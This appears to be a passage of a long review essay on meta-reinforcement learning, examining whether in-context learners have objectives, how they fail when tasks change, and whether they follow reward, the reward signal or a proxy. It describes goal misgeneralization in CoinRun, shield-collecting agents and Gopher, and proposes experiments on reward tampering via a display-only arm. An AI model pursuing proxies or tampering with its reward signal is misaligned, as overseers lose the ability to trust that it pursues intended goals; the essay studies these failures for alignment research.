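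All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested it on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the best policy. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task, in episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

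Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states, using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the original into a state of the simulator, so that the two stay in step and give the same outputs. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the networks very well, but the match was often worse in the other direction. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks may keep distinctions that the Bayesian agents drop. A Bayesian coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A trained network may still distinguish the two sequences, since nothing in the training penalized it for storing more information than it needed. No single translation of the Bayesian state can then match both network states.

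Part of the match in the internal states is also weaker evidence than it looks, because for bandits even untrained networks had states that corresponded fairly well to the Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network sends almost every history to a different state, so a flexible enough translation can recover the counts from that state. The match in outputs is therefore more informative than the match in internal states.

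Even a perfect equivalence in both directions would not have shown that the networks pursue an objective. The Bayes-optimal bandit player keeps a record of wins and losses for each arm and acts by comparing Gittins indices that the researchers computed in advance. The researchers had to consider future rewards to compute the indices, but the player only looks them up. As with the bottle cap, the search took place during design. An outer loop could likewise do all the searching for a good policy and leave behind a network that only carries it out.

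Some evidence suggests that trained networks do something that requires less computation than Bayesian calculation. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) tested predictors on sequences longer than those used in training, and all of them got worse as the sequences grew.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* interprets the decline as a sign of amortized inference, in which a network learns a fast substitute for the Bayesian calculation. An exact calculation would not become less accurate with length. The substitute can still work somewhat beyond its training length. In examples from Mikulik and colleagues, networks trained on 20 steps still played well for 30.

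Exploration alone does not show that an agent has a long-term objective, although giving up reward now to learn something useful can look like concern for later reward. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents on tasks that included a three-armed bandit. In one condition, the outer loop gave an action no credit for reward in later episodes, but the agents still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. Their choices were random at first and became more definite as results accumulated. Early exploration can therefore come from a habit of acting randomly when there is little evidence to go on.

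### An agent without the means to learn

If behaviour is ambiguous, a control experiment may help show what the network's memory is for. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, compared RL-squared with an agent whose memory they erased after every attempt at a task. From the second attempt on, they told this agent which task it was in. It could not carry a learning process from one attempt to the next.

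Their bandit had two arms, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that never gave any, and each task period lasted ten pulls. Both agents picked an arm at random and then stayed with the rewarding arm, earning an average total of 9.5. The second environment was a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Both agents searched for the goal on the first attempt and walked straight to it on the second, and both averaged 15.5 steps. Alver and Precup conclude that the activations of RL-squared serve as a belief about which task the agent is in.

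The equal scores are weaker support for this than they seem. No player can average more than 9.5 in that bandit, because the first pull is a guess, so any two agents that reach the optimum will tie. Alver and Precup also did not read the belief out of the activations. The control does show that, in these environments, being told the task adequately replaces everything the network carries over between attempts. With only two possible tasks, "learning" means finding out which of two known routines to run.

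That is an experimental version of Shah's view, which explains simple cases well. As the range of tasks grows, the view gives less reason to doubt that the fast learner has an objective. AdA faces far more possible tasks than any network could store separate routines for, so it can't identify a task and work out what to do in it just by choosing from a list.

Alver and Precup also offer an explanation of the model-based behaviour that had impressed Scholl. An agent that infers its task from what happens needs some model of how actions lead to outcomes in each task. But it can use this model to interpret the past without comparing possible futures, and only comparing futures would count as search.

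### Looking inside the networks

A mesa-optimizer is defined by its internal structure, so the most direct evidence has to come from the network's activations. Much of the work on activations looks for beliefs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares ordinary RL-squared with a version that has extra modules trained to make predictions, and finds that these modules bring the internal representation closer to the Bayesian one. Training on reward alone evidently doesn't ensure that a network represents its beliefs this way. A belief about the task is also different from an objective, even if pursuing the objective depends on the belief.

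Other studies look for learning algorithms, and the natural candidate is temporal-difference learning, the standard method built on the reward prediction error δ. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a Transformer with suitable fixed weights can run this method exactly on the experience in its context, with each layer performing one round of updates. However, the proof covers processes in which rewards arrive without anyone choosing actions, so the network estimates how much reward is coming but has nothing to pursue.

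In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the same method in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In each of the 30 rounds of their main task, the model made two left-or-right choices and then received a reward. The choices in the first seven rounds were random, and the model often found the best sequence. A learner that counts future reward described its choices better than one that counts only immediate reward.

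To search the model's activations, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks followed the fitted learner's prediction errors with a correlation of 0.58. When they switched this feature off, the model earned less reward and its choices fitted the learner less well. Switching off a feature unrelated to prediction errors did not worsen this fit. This is good evidence for a learning process because the feature affects behaviour, although a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

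This is much weaker evidence that the model has an objective. The prompt had told the model to maximize reward, so any aim may have come from the instructions. In another experiment, the model only had to predict the moves of a separate learner crossing a grid. Features resembling prediction errors appeared again, and removing four of them made the predictions worse. The values in the model's activations in that experiment described what another agent was pursuing. Demircan and colleagues also found similar error signals when the model read a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards. A system can evidently use this machinery to learn what tends to follow what, whether or not it has an objective.

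The interventions on Llama damaged its play. A more telling experiment would change the feature thought to represent the objective and test whether the model then works just as skilfully toward a different outcome. That result would be much stronger evidence that the feature represents a goal.

Planning is closer still to what the definition requires, and Fang and Rajan (2025) tested for it in *From Memories to Maps*. They gave a three-layer Transformer a record of another agent's path through a new environment, either a 5 × 5 grid or a branching maze, and asked for the best move from a given place. In the grid, the network performed nearly at its best once the record included a single encounter with the reward. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the goal, the network chose the shortest route in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices, and that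 route often passed through places it had never seen.

Fang and Rajan could not match the network's method to standard model-based planning or to standard model-free learning, although most observers would call its behavior planning. As the network read the record, it stored partly worked-out results alongside its memories and used these results when it had to choose. Some of that earlier work may count as search. A simpler reading is also possible, because Fang and Rajan trained the network on the correct move for each situation, as found by an optimal planner, rather than by reward. The network could learn to supply those moves without comparing outcomes.

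## When the learner's assumptions no longer fit the tasks

An in-context learner is fast because its weights already encode assumptions about the tasks it will meet. When the tasks change, those assumptions can mislead it. It may still repeat actions that were rewarded and move toward whatever seems to offer the most reward, but misjudge where the reward is. This is a capability failure, and it can happen whether or not the network has an objective.

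Wang and colleagues tested for such failures in 2016 with five kinds of two-armed bandit. In one kind, each arm's payout probability was drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. In the other four, the two probabilities added up to one: 0.9 and 0.1 (easy), 0.75 and 0.25 (medium), 0.6 and 0.4 (hard), or a random pair. They trained networks on each kind and tested every network on all five.

Training on linked arms hurt performance on unrelated arms. Networks trained on unrelated arms had not learned that one arm reveals something about the other, so they did worse on linked bandits than networks trained on any linked kind. Among the linked bandits, networks trained on the easy or medium level did well on random pairs, and on the hard level they did as well as networks trained on hard bandits, or slightly better. Networks trained on hard bandits did poorly on the other linked kinds.

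*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* repeated the whole grid with an evolution strategy as the outer loop and got similar average results. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on which algorithm trains the weights.

Part of the pattern arises because the same policy is optimal for every linked bandit. A win on the left and a loss on the right are equally good evidence for the left arm, so the best policy is to pull whichever arm the count k favors. The levels differ only in how strong the evidence is, with each step of k multiplying the odds by 9 at the easy level, 3 at the medium level and 1.5 at the hard level. The best policy depends only on whether k is positive or negative, so these differences don't change it.

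The networks trained on hard bandits therefore did poorly elsewhere because their training was imperfect, not because their tasks had taught them a false assumption. Over 100 pulls, the best player beats guessing by about 39 units on easy bandits and 24 on medium ones, but by fewer than 8 on hard ones, so building a good learner improves the outer loop's results much less on hard bandits. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the hard problem may be the cause.

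Unrelated arms are a different matter, because there even a perfectly trained player would fail.

### A player that never settles

Suppose the ideal player for the medium level meets a bandit whose left arm pays with probability 0.2 and whose right arm pays with probability 0.4. The player expects one arm to pay with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The best policy is to always pull the right arm, which earns an average of 0.4 per pull.

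As before, left wins and right losses raise k by 1, and left losses and right wins lower it by 1.

| k | Arm pulled | Chance that k rises | Chance that k falls | Average change in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Left, pays 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Negative | Right, pays 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

Whether k is positive or negative, it tends to drift back toward zero, because both arms lose more often than they win and the player counts every loss on one arm as evidence for the other. After a few losses on the right arm, the player switches to the left arm, loses even more often there, and switches back.

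Since k never wanders off for good, its rises and falls must cancel in the long run:

0.6 × (share of pulls on the left) = 0.2 × (share of pulls on the right)

The player therefore pulls the right arm three times as often as the left, or 75 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35 per pull, which is more than the 0.30 from guessing but 0.05 less than the best policy gets. The total loss grows with the length of the game, reaching 5 units after 100 pulls and 50 after 1,000. On the bandits it was made for, the same player loses only about one unit in total, however long it plays.

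About 43 percent of the time, k is −2 or lower, so the player is at least 90 percent sure that the right arm pays 0.75. About 4 percent of the time, it is equally sure of the left arm. Neither belief lasts, because the player considers only two descriptions of the bandit and both are false.

When both arms pay more than half the time, the same assumption causes the opposite problem. If the left arm pays with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.8, each win makes the player more committed to its current arm, and in about 23 percent of games it settles permanently on the worse one. If one arm pays more than half the time and the other less, the player ends up on the better arm. This is true of half of all random unrelated pairs, so the false assumption causes lasting harm only in the other half.

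A trained network may behave differently from this ideal player. At the medium level, both arms rarely keep losing for long, so the network had little training in how to respond when they do. Each training episode also lasted exactly 100 pulls, and the networks received the pull number as an input, so training did not shape what they would do after the last pull. Wang and colleagues measured average regret over many random bandits, which confirms that training on linked arms hurts performance on unrelated arms but does not show whether their networks switched back and forth in this way.

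In every version of the example, the player chooses the arm that it expects to give more reward, based on its evidence. Goal misgeneralization would require it to competently pursue something other than reward.

### Whether more experience helps

A learner is consistent if it reaches the best policy on any task, given enough experience. The ideal player above is not consistent, since no number of pulls would raise its average above 0.35. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) explains why RL-squared is not guaranteed to be consistent. The network's activations may be unable to represent an unfamiliar task. Even if they can, the fixed weights may not respond correctly to that representation.

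Further weight updates can in principle remove this limit, because the update rule does not depend on the training tasks. MAML, another form of meta-RL, relies on this. Its outer loop finds starting weights from which a few ordinary updates produce good behavior on a new task. Researchers usually call MAML consistent for that reason, although Xiong and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with large networks has no strict guarantee either.

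To see what the property is worth in practice, they trained agents on one range of tasks and tested them on another. In the navigation task, for example, the agent starts at the center of a circle and has to find a goal somewhere on the edge. An agent might train with goals only on the left and then face goals on the right. Other tasks used simulated bodies that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. They scored each method as

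score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

where R is the reward earned by the trained agent after adapting, by an untrained network, or by a network trained from scratch on the test task. A score of 1 means that the agent ended up as good as one trained from scratch, and 0 means that it was no better than an untrained network.

| Change of task | RL-squared, weights frozen | RL-squared, weights updated | MAML |
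|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation to a new side | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Running at a new speed | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| From a set speed to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| From one simulated body to another | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

With frozen weights, RL-squared was no better than an untrained network in three of the five cases, and in ordinary navigation it was worse. An untrained agent wanders near the center, while an agent trained on one side may head in the wrong direction. Updating the weights improved every score.

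The comparison is unequal because the frozen network had only a few attempts at each new task, while the updated network had two to ten million steps, a fifth to a half of its original training. The updates restored slow learning but did not make the fast learner better at handling surprises. In ordinary navigation, the updated network usually took longer to reach its best performance than one trained from scratch, so its earlier training had slowed it down.

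MAML's score of zero in the second row shows that a theoretically consistent method can still fail to learn. In this setting, the agent gets no reward until it comes close to the goal. MAML searched only the side where goals had been during training, so it never received a reward and its weight updates stayed at zero. The definition of consistency assumes that the agent will collect useful data, but the agent's assumptions determine where it searches.

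A third method, VariBAD, had the same problem when its weights were frozen. VariBAD resembles RL-squared but trains a separate part of the network to identify the current task. After training on goals to the left, its agent followed a fixed path left and explored nowhere else. When Xiong and colleagues let the weights change, the agent began to wander and sometimes found the goal on the right. It wandered partly because the updates disturbed its behavior.

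Performance usually depended on how much the tasks had changed. Agents adapted better to goals on a neighboring side than on the opposite side, and better to similar speeds than to very different ones. But the size of a change is hard to judge in advance. Agents that had learned to run at a set speed in one direction adapted surprisingly well to running as far as possible in the other, perhaps because they already knew how to run.

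Xiong and colleagues found that continued updating could also slightly lower performance on familiar tasks. An agent would therefore benefit from recognizing an unfamiliar task before it starts changing its weights, but they leave open how it could do this.

These results suggest different things about animals depending on what the weights represent. If they represent the genome, further updates correspond to further generations of selection, which come too late for the individual facing the new environment. If they represent synapses, as in the prefrontal theory, the updates correspond to slower learning within the same life, which an animal can still use when its fast learning fails.

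### Building in a more general method

Engineers can also reduce the damage by limiting which assumptions the outer loop can create. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example of the danger. If the first arm gives much more reward than the second in nearly all training bandits, a recurrent network will learn to pull the first arm regardless of the rewards it receives. That is the best policy on those bandits, but the network no longer learns from reward and will fail wherever the second arm is better.

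A hand-written learning rule usually can't make this mistake, because it treats all arms alike. The paper gives a learned rule the same property by replacing each connection in a network with a small recurrent network, all with the same weights. The outer loop can then shape the general rule but can't create a separate one for the first arm.

In one test, the agent moved around a grid with a heart worth 1 point and a trap worth −1. After training, an ordinary recurrent network went straight to the hearts. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, it kept collecting hearts and lost points. The symmetric network had to learn from its rewards which object was good, so it performed equally well after the swap. It also worked on standard control problems when the experimenters shuffled the order of its inputs and actions. A version trained only on a grid world could even learn to balance a pole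 on a cart, although that experiment rewarded steady progress and scrambled the inputs during training to prepare the network for unfamiliar inputs.

This flexibility made the symmetric network slower on the original grid, where it started with almost no reward, while the ordinary network collected hearts from the first attempt. An assumption that saves time on familiar tasks also causes errors when the tasks change, so an engineer can't remove all of the risk without losing some of the speed.

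Symmetry also removes only some assumptions. A symmetric network can still learn to assume that two payout probabilities add up to one, because that assumption applies equally to both arms. On the bandit grid, the symmetric and ordinary networks performed about equally well.

A method called RL-cubed leaves the network free to form its own assumptions but gives it a second source of advice. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2025), in *RL³*, run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm inside each task, alongside the network. The algorithm starts from nothing and keeps a record of where each action led and what it paid. From this record it estimates the value of every action a in every state s, using the rule

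Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action that can follow. The network receives these estimates, along with counts of how often it has tried each action, in addition to the usual inputs. The algorithm discards its estimates when a new task begins.

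The estimates don't depend on the training distribution, and they become more accurate with more experience. For the bandit with payouts of 0.2 and 0.4, they are the average payout of each arm so far, and they would eventually show that the right arm is better. But they help only if the network uses them, and a network trained only on linked arms could ignore them, because k already contains all the information it needs on those bandits.

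Bhatia and colleagues compared RL-cubed with a strengthened version of RL-squared that used a Transformer. On bandits with five arms and 500 pulls, the two scored almost the same, at 393.2 and 392.1 units. When the payout probabilities came from a different distribution, RL-cubed scored 434.9 and RL-squared 430.2. Each of those figures has a standard error of 2.8, so the bandit results are weak evidence that the two methods differ.

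Longer and more complicated tasks gave clearer results. On random problems with ten states and five actions, the two methods performed similarly for up to about 500 steps. With more steps, RL-cubed kept improving while RL-squared got worse, on both familiar and changed problems. RL-cubed also did better in grid worlds where the agent had to find a goal while avoiding obstacles and dangerous tiles. It stayed ahead when the experimenters added obstacles or hazards, or moved all goals to the corners. When they made the agent's movements fully predictable, both methods improved, but RL-cubed gained 80 percent more points, probably because predictable movements let the value estimates settle sooner. When they added slippery tiles, both lost about the same amount.

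These changes are fairly mild, since the agent still sees its position on a grid, has the same actions, and looks for a goal. The reported results also come from the middle one of three training runs. The method assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the task. The version that Bhatia and colleagues tested also needs a limited number of distinct states, which rules out most robots. On the larger grids, the method roughly doubled the computation per task, although estimating values for pairs of neighboring tiles reduced the increase to 10 percent.

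RL-cubed is also a less useful model of evolution than RL-squared. Programmers wrote the part that calculates how much reward each action will bring, so if the whole system keeps seeking reward in an unfamiliar task, that is partly due to their code and not to the outer loop.

### What a network picks up from its tasks

So far, the learner's assumptions have matched the rule that generated its training tasks. But a network can do well on such tasks without learning the rule, which makes it much harder to predict where the network will fail. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) compared what people and networks had learned.

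The player sees a 7 × 7 board of covered tiles with one red tile exposed, and has to uncover all the other red tiles while hitting as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop, produced by repeatedly applying a simple rule. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues made boards without such a rule but with similar numbers of red tiles and similar patterns of neighboring colors. To do this, they trained a separate network on the rule-based boards to predict each tile's color from all the others, then used its predictions to generate new boards one tile at a time.

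One RL-squared agent trained on a million rule-based boards, and another trained on boards without a rule. Fifty people, 25 for each kind, played 24 boards without any training. People made fewer mistakes on the rule-based boards, while the agents made fewer on the boards without a rule. On rule-based boards, people also chose better in the second half of a game, as one would expect if they first worked out the shape and then followed it, while the agents got worse. Once people recognized a chain, they continued along it without a mistake, but the agents still tried tiles off to the side.

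Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a convolutional layer, which makes patterns among neighboring tiles easier to detect. It then beat people on the boards without a rule but still lost to them on the boards with one, so it was not simply a worse player. A network's design therefore affects what it learns from its training tasks, by making some regularities easier to pick up than others. This design favored statistical patterns over the rule that had produced them.

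This is only indirect evidence about changed tasks, because each agent faced new boards of the kind it had trained on. An agent that relies on typical patterns might do badly on a larger board, where someone who knows the rule for a chain could continue it, but Kumar and colleagues did not test this. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people came with a lifetime of experience with lines, branches and loops, while the agents had only the boards. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple network might learn such rules from a much richer set of tasks, though it might need an impractical amount of data.

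### How far broader training helps

A learner trained on a wider range of tasks can correct a false assumption because it has an alternative to consider. Suppose that one training bandit in a hundred has unrelated arms, and return to the bandit that pays 0.2 and 0.4. The ideal player now starts out 99 percent sure that the arms are linked. If it goes on choosing as before, the results lower its confidence to 50 percent after roughly 30 pulls. From then on it can increasingly judge each arm by that arm's own results, so it no longer has to lose 0.05 per pull forever.

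An actual outer loop might never produce this player. Recognizing unrelated arms would save at most about 5 units in a 100-pull game on a bandit like this one. Only one game in a hundred uses such a bandit, so the average saving is at most about 0.05 units per game, which random variation in rewards could easily hide. A kind of task therefore has to appear in training often enough, or matter enough, to affect the weights. The Adaptive Agent's failure to use one object as a tool, a skill its training rarely required, may have had the same cause.

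Results from larger systems are still good reason to think that training on a broader range of tasks helps. The Adaptive Agent improved with a larger pool of training tasks, and in 2026 both Lin and colleagues and Polubarov and colleagues reported gains on held-out tasks. But held-out tasks can differ from the training tasks by very different amounts. The Adaptive Agent's thousand test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks, so its results are evidence about new combinations of familiar parts. Lin and colleagues tested on new games, which differed more from the training tasks, but their language models had already learned a great deal from text.

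The usual definitions don't specify how large a change each of these tests involves. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) note that researchers generally assume all tasks in a distribution share the same kind of observations, so moving to a new kind falls outside the standard setup. They also warn that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell how far the abilities of large general agents amount to genuine meta-learning. An agent might do well on a supposedly new task because it can learn new things, or because its training already included something similar.

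The work of 2025 and 2026 indicates that broader training widens the range of tasks on which an in-context learner does well, and that adding a general method, such as the value estimates in RL-cubed, can widen it further. But no experiment has shown that either makes a learner with frozen weights reliable on arbitrary new tasks.

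## Whether the learner follows reward, the reward signal or a proxy

A learner that fails on changed tasks because of wrong assumptions may still be pursuing reward. The argument from evolution is about learners that competently pursue something other than reward. To find out whether an in-context learner does this, an experimenter has to separate reward from the quantities that rose and fell with it during training.

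A network trained with RL-squared could learn to follow at least three things. The first is the actual reward, which the environment gives and the outer loop adds up. The second is the reward input, the number the network receives as its latest reward. The third is a proxy, which is anything else that went with reward in training, such as a light above the better arm. If all three always agree during training, networks that follow different ones get the same total reward, so the outer loop cannot select between them.

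*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by behavior. The system must be capable of doing what its trainers intended on the new tasks, but its behavior must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. It counts as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would bring out the intended behavior. The system doesn't have to search or represent a goal internally, so the definition covers many networks that are not mesa-optimizers.

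The remedy for a failure depends on whether the learner has mistaken beliefs or the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving a faulty world model helps, but if the reward model is faulty, a better world model can make matters worse because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Likewise, better information would help a learner deceived by a false reward signal, but not one that wants the signal itself.

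### Inverting the reward input

In 2019 Hubinger called the reward input a reward side-channel and proposed falsifying it after training. The result would be hard to interpret. Suppose the left arm of a two-armed bandit pays out with probability 0.75 and the right arm with probability 0.25, and the experimenter inverts the reward input so that the network sees 0 when it wins and 1 when it loses.

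| Arm | Chance that it pays 1 | Chance that the display shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last column is the input the network would get on a normal bandit whose right arm is good. About half of its training bandits were like that. A frozen network's choices depend only on its weights, its inputs and chance. These are the same in both cases, so the network behaves as it would on the normal bandit. If it learned the task well, it settles on the right arm and earns 0.25 per pull instead of 0.75.

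Each pull pays 1 minus whatever the display shows, so better learners earn less. Over 100 pulls, the best player reaches a displayed total of about 74 and earns about 26. A player who stays after a displayed win and switches after a displayed loss earns about 38, and one who pulls at random still earns 50. An experimenter can calculate these totals in advance without knowing anything about the network's goals.

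At least three kinds of network would produce this result. One pursues actual payouts and uses the display as evidence about them. Another aims to make the display show 1. A third is the bare counter, which keeps a tally and doesn't represent reward. An investor who receives false account statements will also move money into the worst fund, but this doesn't show that the investor cares only about the statements.

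Training on some inverted displays would not solve the problem. Suppose the display is inverted in 10 percent of training bandits, while the outer loop still counts actual payouts. A normal bandit with a good right arm and an inverted one with a good left arm produce the same displays with the same probabilities. The odds therefore stay at 9 to 1 in favor of the normal one, whatever the player sees. Even a player who knows about the inversions and cares only about payouts should always follow the display.

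The player needs a second source of information. Suppose a coin sometimes drops into view, but only when an arm pays. A single coin that appears while the display shows 0 proves that the display is inverted. A player who wants payouts should then read the display backward, while one who wants the display to show 1 has no reason to play differently.

The interpretation of this test would still depend on how the network was trained. If its training included coins that contradicted the display, the outer loop directly favored networks that followed the coins over the display, and a success would mainly show that training had worked. A more informative design would keep the two signals in agreement throughout training but sometimes hide one of them. The experimenter could then check that the network learns from either signal alone before making them conflict for the first time.

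Even then, a network that kept following the display might be pursuing the displayed signal itself or merely treating it as better evidence of reward than the coin. Varying the signals' reliability in training could help separate these explanations, because a network that uses the display as evidence should rely on it less when it is less reliable. Another option is to add a third arm that always makes the display show 1 but never drops a coin. If a network had learned to read coins and still pulled this arm, that would be much stronger evidence that it pursues the signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward, as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization. The third arm would give the network a very simple way to tamper with its reward signal.

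### Altered prediction errors

The sixth simulation in the 2018 prefrontal paper is probably the closest published experiment to Hubinger's proposal, although Wang and colleagues designed it to explain the results of a rat study, not to test for goals.

"Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system" points out that a fast learner doesn't have to receive reward as a number, because any signal that reliably goes with reward would do, such as the taste of juice. Dopamine could also carry the information. It would then have two roles, slowly changing synapses and signaling to the prefrontal network how the last choice turned out. When the paper's network received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, it behaved much as before on the tasks from the first five simulations.

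In Stopper and colleagues' rat study, one lever always gave a small reward and the other, risky lever sometimes gave a large one. Blocking dopamine activity while a lever delivered food made the rats choose that lever less. Triggering dopamine release when the risky lever gave no food made them choose it more.

In the simulated version, a safe arm always gave a reward of 1, and a risky arm gave 4 with probability 0.5 or 0.125. The risky arm's average reward was therefore either 2 or 0.5, and the agent had to find out which. It made five forced pulls of each arm and then 20 free choices. The agent consisted of two recurrent networks, a critic and an actor. The critic received the actual rewards and estimated how much reward was still to come. The actor received the prediction error calculated from the critic's estimate and chose the arms.

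After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and changed only the prediction error that reached the actor.

| Event | Change to the prediction error | Roughly how the event now appears | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky arm pays 4 | −4 | As a failure | Away from the risky arm |
| Safe arm pays 1 | −1 | As no reward | Toward the risky arm |
| Risky arm pays nothing | +1 | As a small reward | Toward the risky arm |

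The shifts resembled those in the rats. Because the network's weights were frozen, the altered signal could only have caused them by changing the network's activity. On the standard account, dopamine changed the rats' choices by changing their synapses. The simulation shows that changes in activity alone could produce the same behavior, but not that they did so in the rats.

The experiment shows that the signal guided the actor's choices. Any conclusion about the actor's goals is a further inference, because one would expect the same result whether the actor wanted reward, wanted the signal or wanted nothing. The critic's estimate brought some information about the true rewards into the prediction error, but the actor had no separate reading to compare it with, so it was in much the same position as the bandit player with an inverted display.

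The rats had more information than the actor, because they still received the food when the experimenters blocked the dopamine signal. The food could have served the same purpose as the coin in the bandit, yet the rats' preference for the lever fell. If a rat's brain uses dopamine to record how well a choice turned out, the rat could enjoy its food as much as ever and still fail to learn which lever was worth pressing. The result therefore doesn't establish that the rats were pursuing dopamine rather than food.

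### A cue that marks the better arm

A proxy can compete with reward even when the reward input is accurate. Suppose a light comes on above one arm at the start of each bandit and usually marks the better one. Let c be the share of training bandits in which the light is right. For a player who has pulled only the lit arm,

odds that the lit arm is good = c / (1 − c) × 3^(wins − losses)

If the light was right 90 percent of the time, the odds start at 9. Two losses bring them to 1, so the player no longer has a reason to prefer the lit arm. A third loss lowers them to 1/3, and the player switches. If the light was right 99 percent of the time, the odds start at 99. Four losses still leave them slightly above 1, and the player switches after the fifth. If the light was always right, the ideal player never switches, however many losses occur.

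Suppose an experimenter tests these players on bandits where the light always marks the worse arm. The table shows average results over 100 pulls. The last column instead uses bandits like those in training, and compares the ideal player with one that always follows the light.

| Light right in training | Losses in a row before switching | Pulls on the worse arm | Total reward | Training reward gained by being ready to switch |
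|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 6 | 72 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 5 | 11 | 69.5 | 0.44 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 15 | 67.5 | 0.04 |
| 100% | Never | 100 | 25 | 0 |

If the light was sometimes wrong in training, the ideal player soon recovers when the light misleads it. Raising the light's accuracy in training from 90 to 99.9 percent makes the player lose only 4.5 more units when it is misled. Raising the accuracy from 99.9 to 100 percent adds another 42.5 units to the loss, because the player can then no longer use reward to correct the proxy.

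Well before the light reached 100 percent, the outer loop might stop at a network that follows the light and ignores its losses, even though training included examples where this was a mistake. This could happen because the benefit of doing better is small compared with chance variation. At 99 percent, a network that learned when to ignore the light would gain less than half a unit per game over one that always followed it, while luck alone typically moves a game's total by about four units.

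A network that always follows a misleading light may want reward but be certain that the light is right, and so treat every loss as bad luck. Or it may just aim for the lit arm. Either way, it would make the same choices here and could satisfy the definition used by Shah and colleagues, because it is perfectly competent at choosing lit arms. A network that follows an inverted reward display could also satisfy the definition. The definition helps predict what a system will do, but doesn't settle whether the system has false beliefs or different wants.

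### Coins, shields and questions

Experiments on trained agents show the same dependence on what varied in training. The usual example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues repeated, an agent trained on such levels ran to the end even when the coin was somewhere else, typically ignoring the coin. It earned almost the same reward when the experimenters made the coin invisible, so it had evidently been hitting the coin by chance on its way.

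Shah and colleagues then trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level, and these agents collected it wherever it appeared. A fairly small amount of variation was enough, just as an occasional error in the light is enough for the ideal bandit player. The comparison isn't exact, because the coin agents could see the coin from the start and didn't have to discover within a level what was worth collecting.

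Some proxies help the agent get reward, which makes them more like a taste for nourishing food than like the end of a level, which is only a place where reward happened to be. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster, unless the agent had a shield. Shields gave no points themselves. The best strategy was to focus on shields while monsters were around and on apples once the monsters were gone.

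Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. When Shah and colleagues ran these agents for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps collected shields at about the same rate as a random agent. The agents trained on 25-step episodes still collected some apples, so their goal was somewhere between the intended one and collecting shields regardless of apples. An experiment that allows for only two possible goals could therefore misdescribe them.

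This training gave points for apples and never for shields, so in principle the agents had enough information to tell the two apart. But preferring shields did little harm in the first 25 steps, so the outer loop selected only weakly against the preference, just as it would against relying on a light that is right 99 percent of the time.

A network with frozen weights can also pick up a proxy from its context. Shah and colleagues prompted DeepMind's language model Gopher with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluated expressions with two unknown variables. In each example, the computer asked for the missing values and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a pointless question first, such as what the value of 6 was, although the prompt said to give the answer once all values were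 known.

Each of the ten examples contained questions, so asking one first fitted them all. The inner loop picked up this proxy without any reward or change to the weights. One could say that Gopher acquired the goal of asking at least one question, but it may just have continued a familiar pattern. The behavior is competent enough to meet the definition, so the definition does not require much.

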